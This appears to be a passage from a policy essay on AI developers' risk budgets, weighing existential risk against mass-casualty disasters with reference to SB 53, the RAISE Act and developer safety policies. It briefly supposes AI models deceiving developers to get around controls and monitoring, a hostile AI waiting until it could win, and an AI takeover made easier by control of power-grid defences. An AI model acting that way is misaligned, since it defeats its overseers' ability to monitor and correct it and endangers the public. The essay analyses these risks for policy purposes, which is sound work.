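The break-in at Hugging Face also led to changes, although it killed no one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in as a reason for stronger safeguards, along with early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyberattack capability in its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that the company is rewriting the framework.

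California and New York also require developers to report some warning signs. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Smaller failures can help us estimate how often developers lose control of a model, but not how often that would end in an existential catastrophe. And because a hostile AI might wait until it could win, ten years without an incident would be as consistent with a hostile AI as with a safe one. The record is more useful for estimating the risks of misuse and accidents, because these come from people and ordinary software faults rather than from an AI that is waiting for its chance.

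Kasirzadeh replies to a version of this objection with the history of aviation, where early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict rules as people learned from decades of failures. Kasirzadeh concedes that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. The difference matters a great deal for existential risk, because engineers could study a crashed plane while other planes kept flying, but an existential catastrophe would not leave the same chance to learn. The comparison with aviation is much better for case A or D.

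The argument is also a better reason to record smaller failures than to count them in the risk budget. A developer could investigate every incident and still leave mass-casualty events out of its budget. Counting each incident against the budget could even discourage the developer from looking for incidents. The budget should cover the probability of future disasters, and past incidents should affect it only by changing that probability.

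Many smaller catastrophes have the same causes as existential ones. Thieves could use a model's stolen weights to design a virus that kills 500 million people or, with a more capable model, one that kills everyone. For several dangers, Anthropic recommends similar protections, including secure storage of weights and safeguards that users can't easily get around, with stricter versions for more capable models. If a safeguard cuts existential risk by 0.1 points and the risk of case A by 5 points, it is worth 0.1 points in an existential-only budget and 0.15 in a weighted one with a weight of 0.01. The safeguard counts as an improvement in both, so the choice between the budgets makes little difference in cases like this.

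Another argument for including mass deaths is that most people would be appalled to learn that a company's risk budget left out disasters that could kill a million people. A disaster of that size would be 20,000 times as deadly as SB 53's threshold. A defender of the existential-only budget can answer that other rules cover such disasters, just as a power company can track meltdown risk separately from workplace injuries.

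That answer would be convincing if other rules limited the risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose it, so a developer with an existential-only budget could have no limit on the chance of killing 500 million people. Developers impose these risks on people who never agreed to them, so those people's view of what is tolerable should count, as it already does when governments use cost-benefit analysis. This holds even though public opinion can't determine how bad a pandemic is for the long-run future.

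### When reducing one risk increases the other

Moving from Q to P cuts the pandemic risk by nine points and adds 0.1 points of existential risk. In general, if a measure cuts the risk of a survivable catastrophe by $a$ points and adds $b$ points of existential risk, it is worth taking when

$$w\times a>b$$

The smaller the disaster, the less existential risk is worth adding to prevent it. Suppose power grid operators could prevent ten attacks like case D by giving an AI system full control of their defenses. If only the deaths count, preventing those attacks is worth about 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. If that control made an AI takeover even slightly easier, the operators should look for another defense.

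Training away bad behavior without finding its cause can create the same conflict. Users suffer fewer accidents, but the developer loses some of its best evidence that the model has dangerous goals.

Delay is a harder case. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add protections while others continued without them, the world could be less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument could be correct, but any developer can use it to excuse a plan that breaks its limits by claiming that a rival would do worse. An industry-wide limit would remove that excuse.

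Often the best response to a conflict is to look for another plan. The choice between P and Q arises because outside researchers need access to the model, but publishing its weights is only one way to provide it. The EU code requires companies to give independent evaluators access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and allows them to do this on their own premises or equipment. Suppose this achieved most of the benefit of publication, with an existential risk of 0.42% and a pandemic risk of 1.5%. The new plan would meet both separate limits. It would also beat Q if the weight given to case A were above about 0.002, and P if it were below 0.16, so people who disagreed about that weight by a factor of 50 could still choose the same plan.
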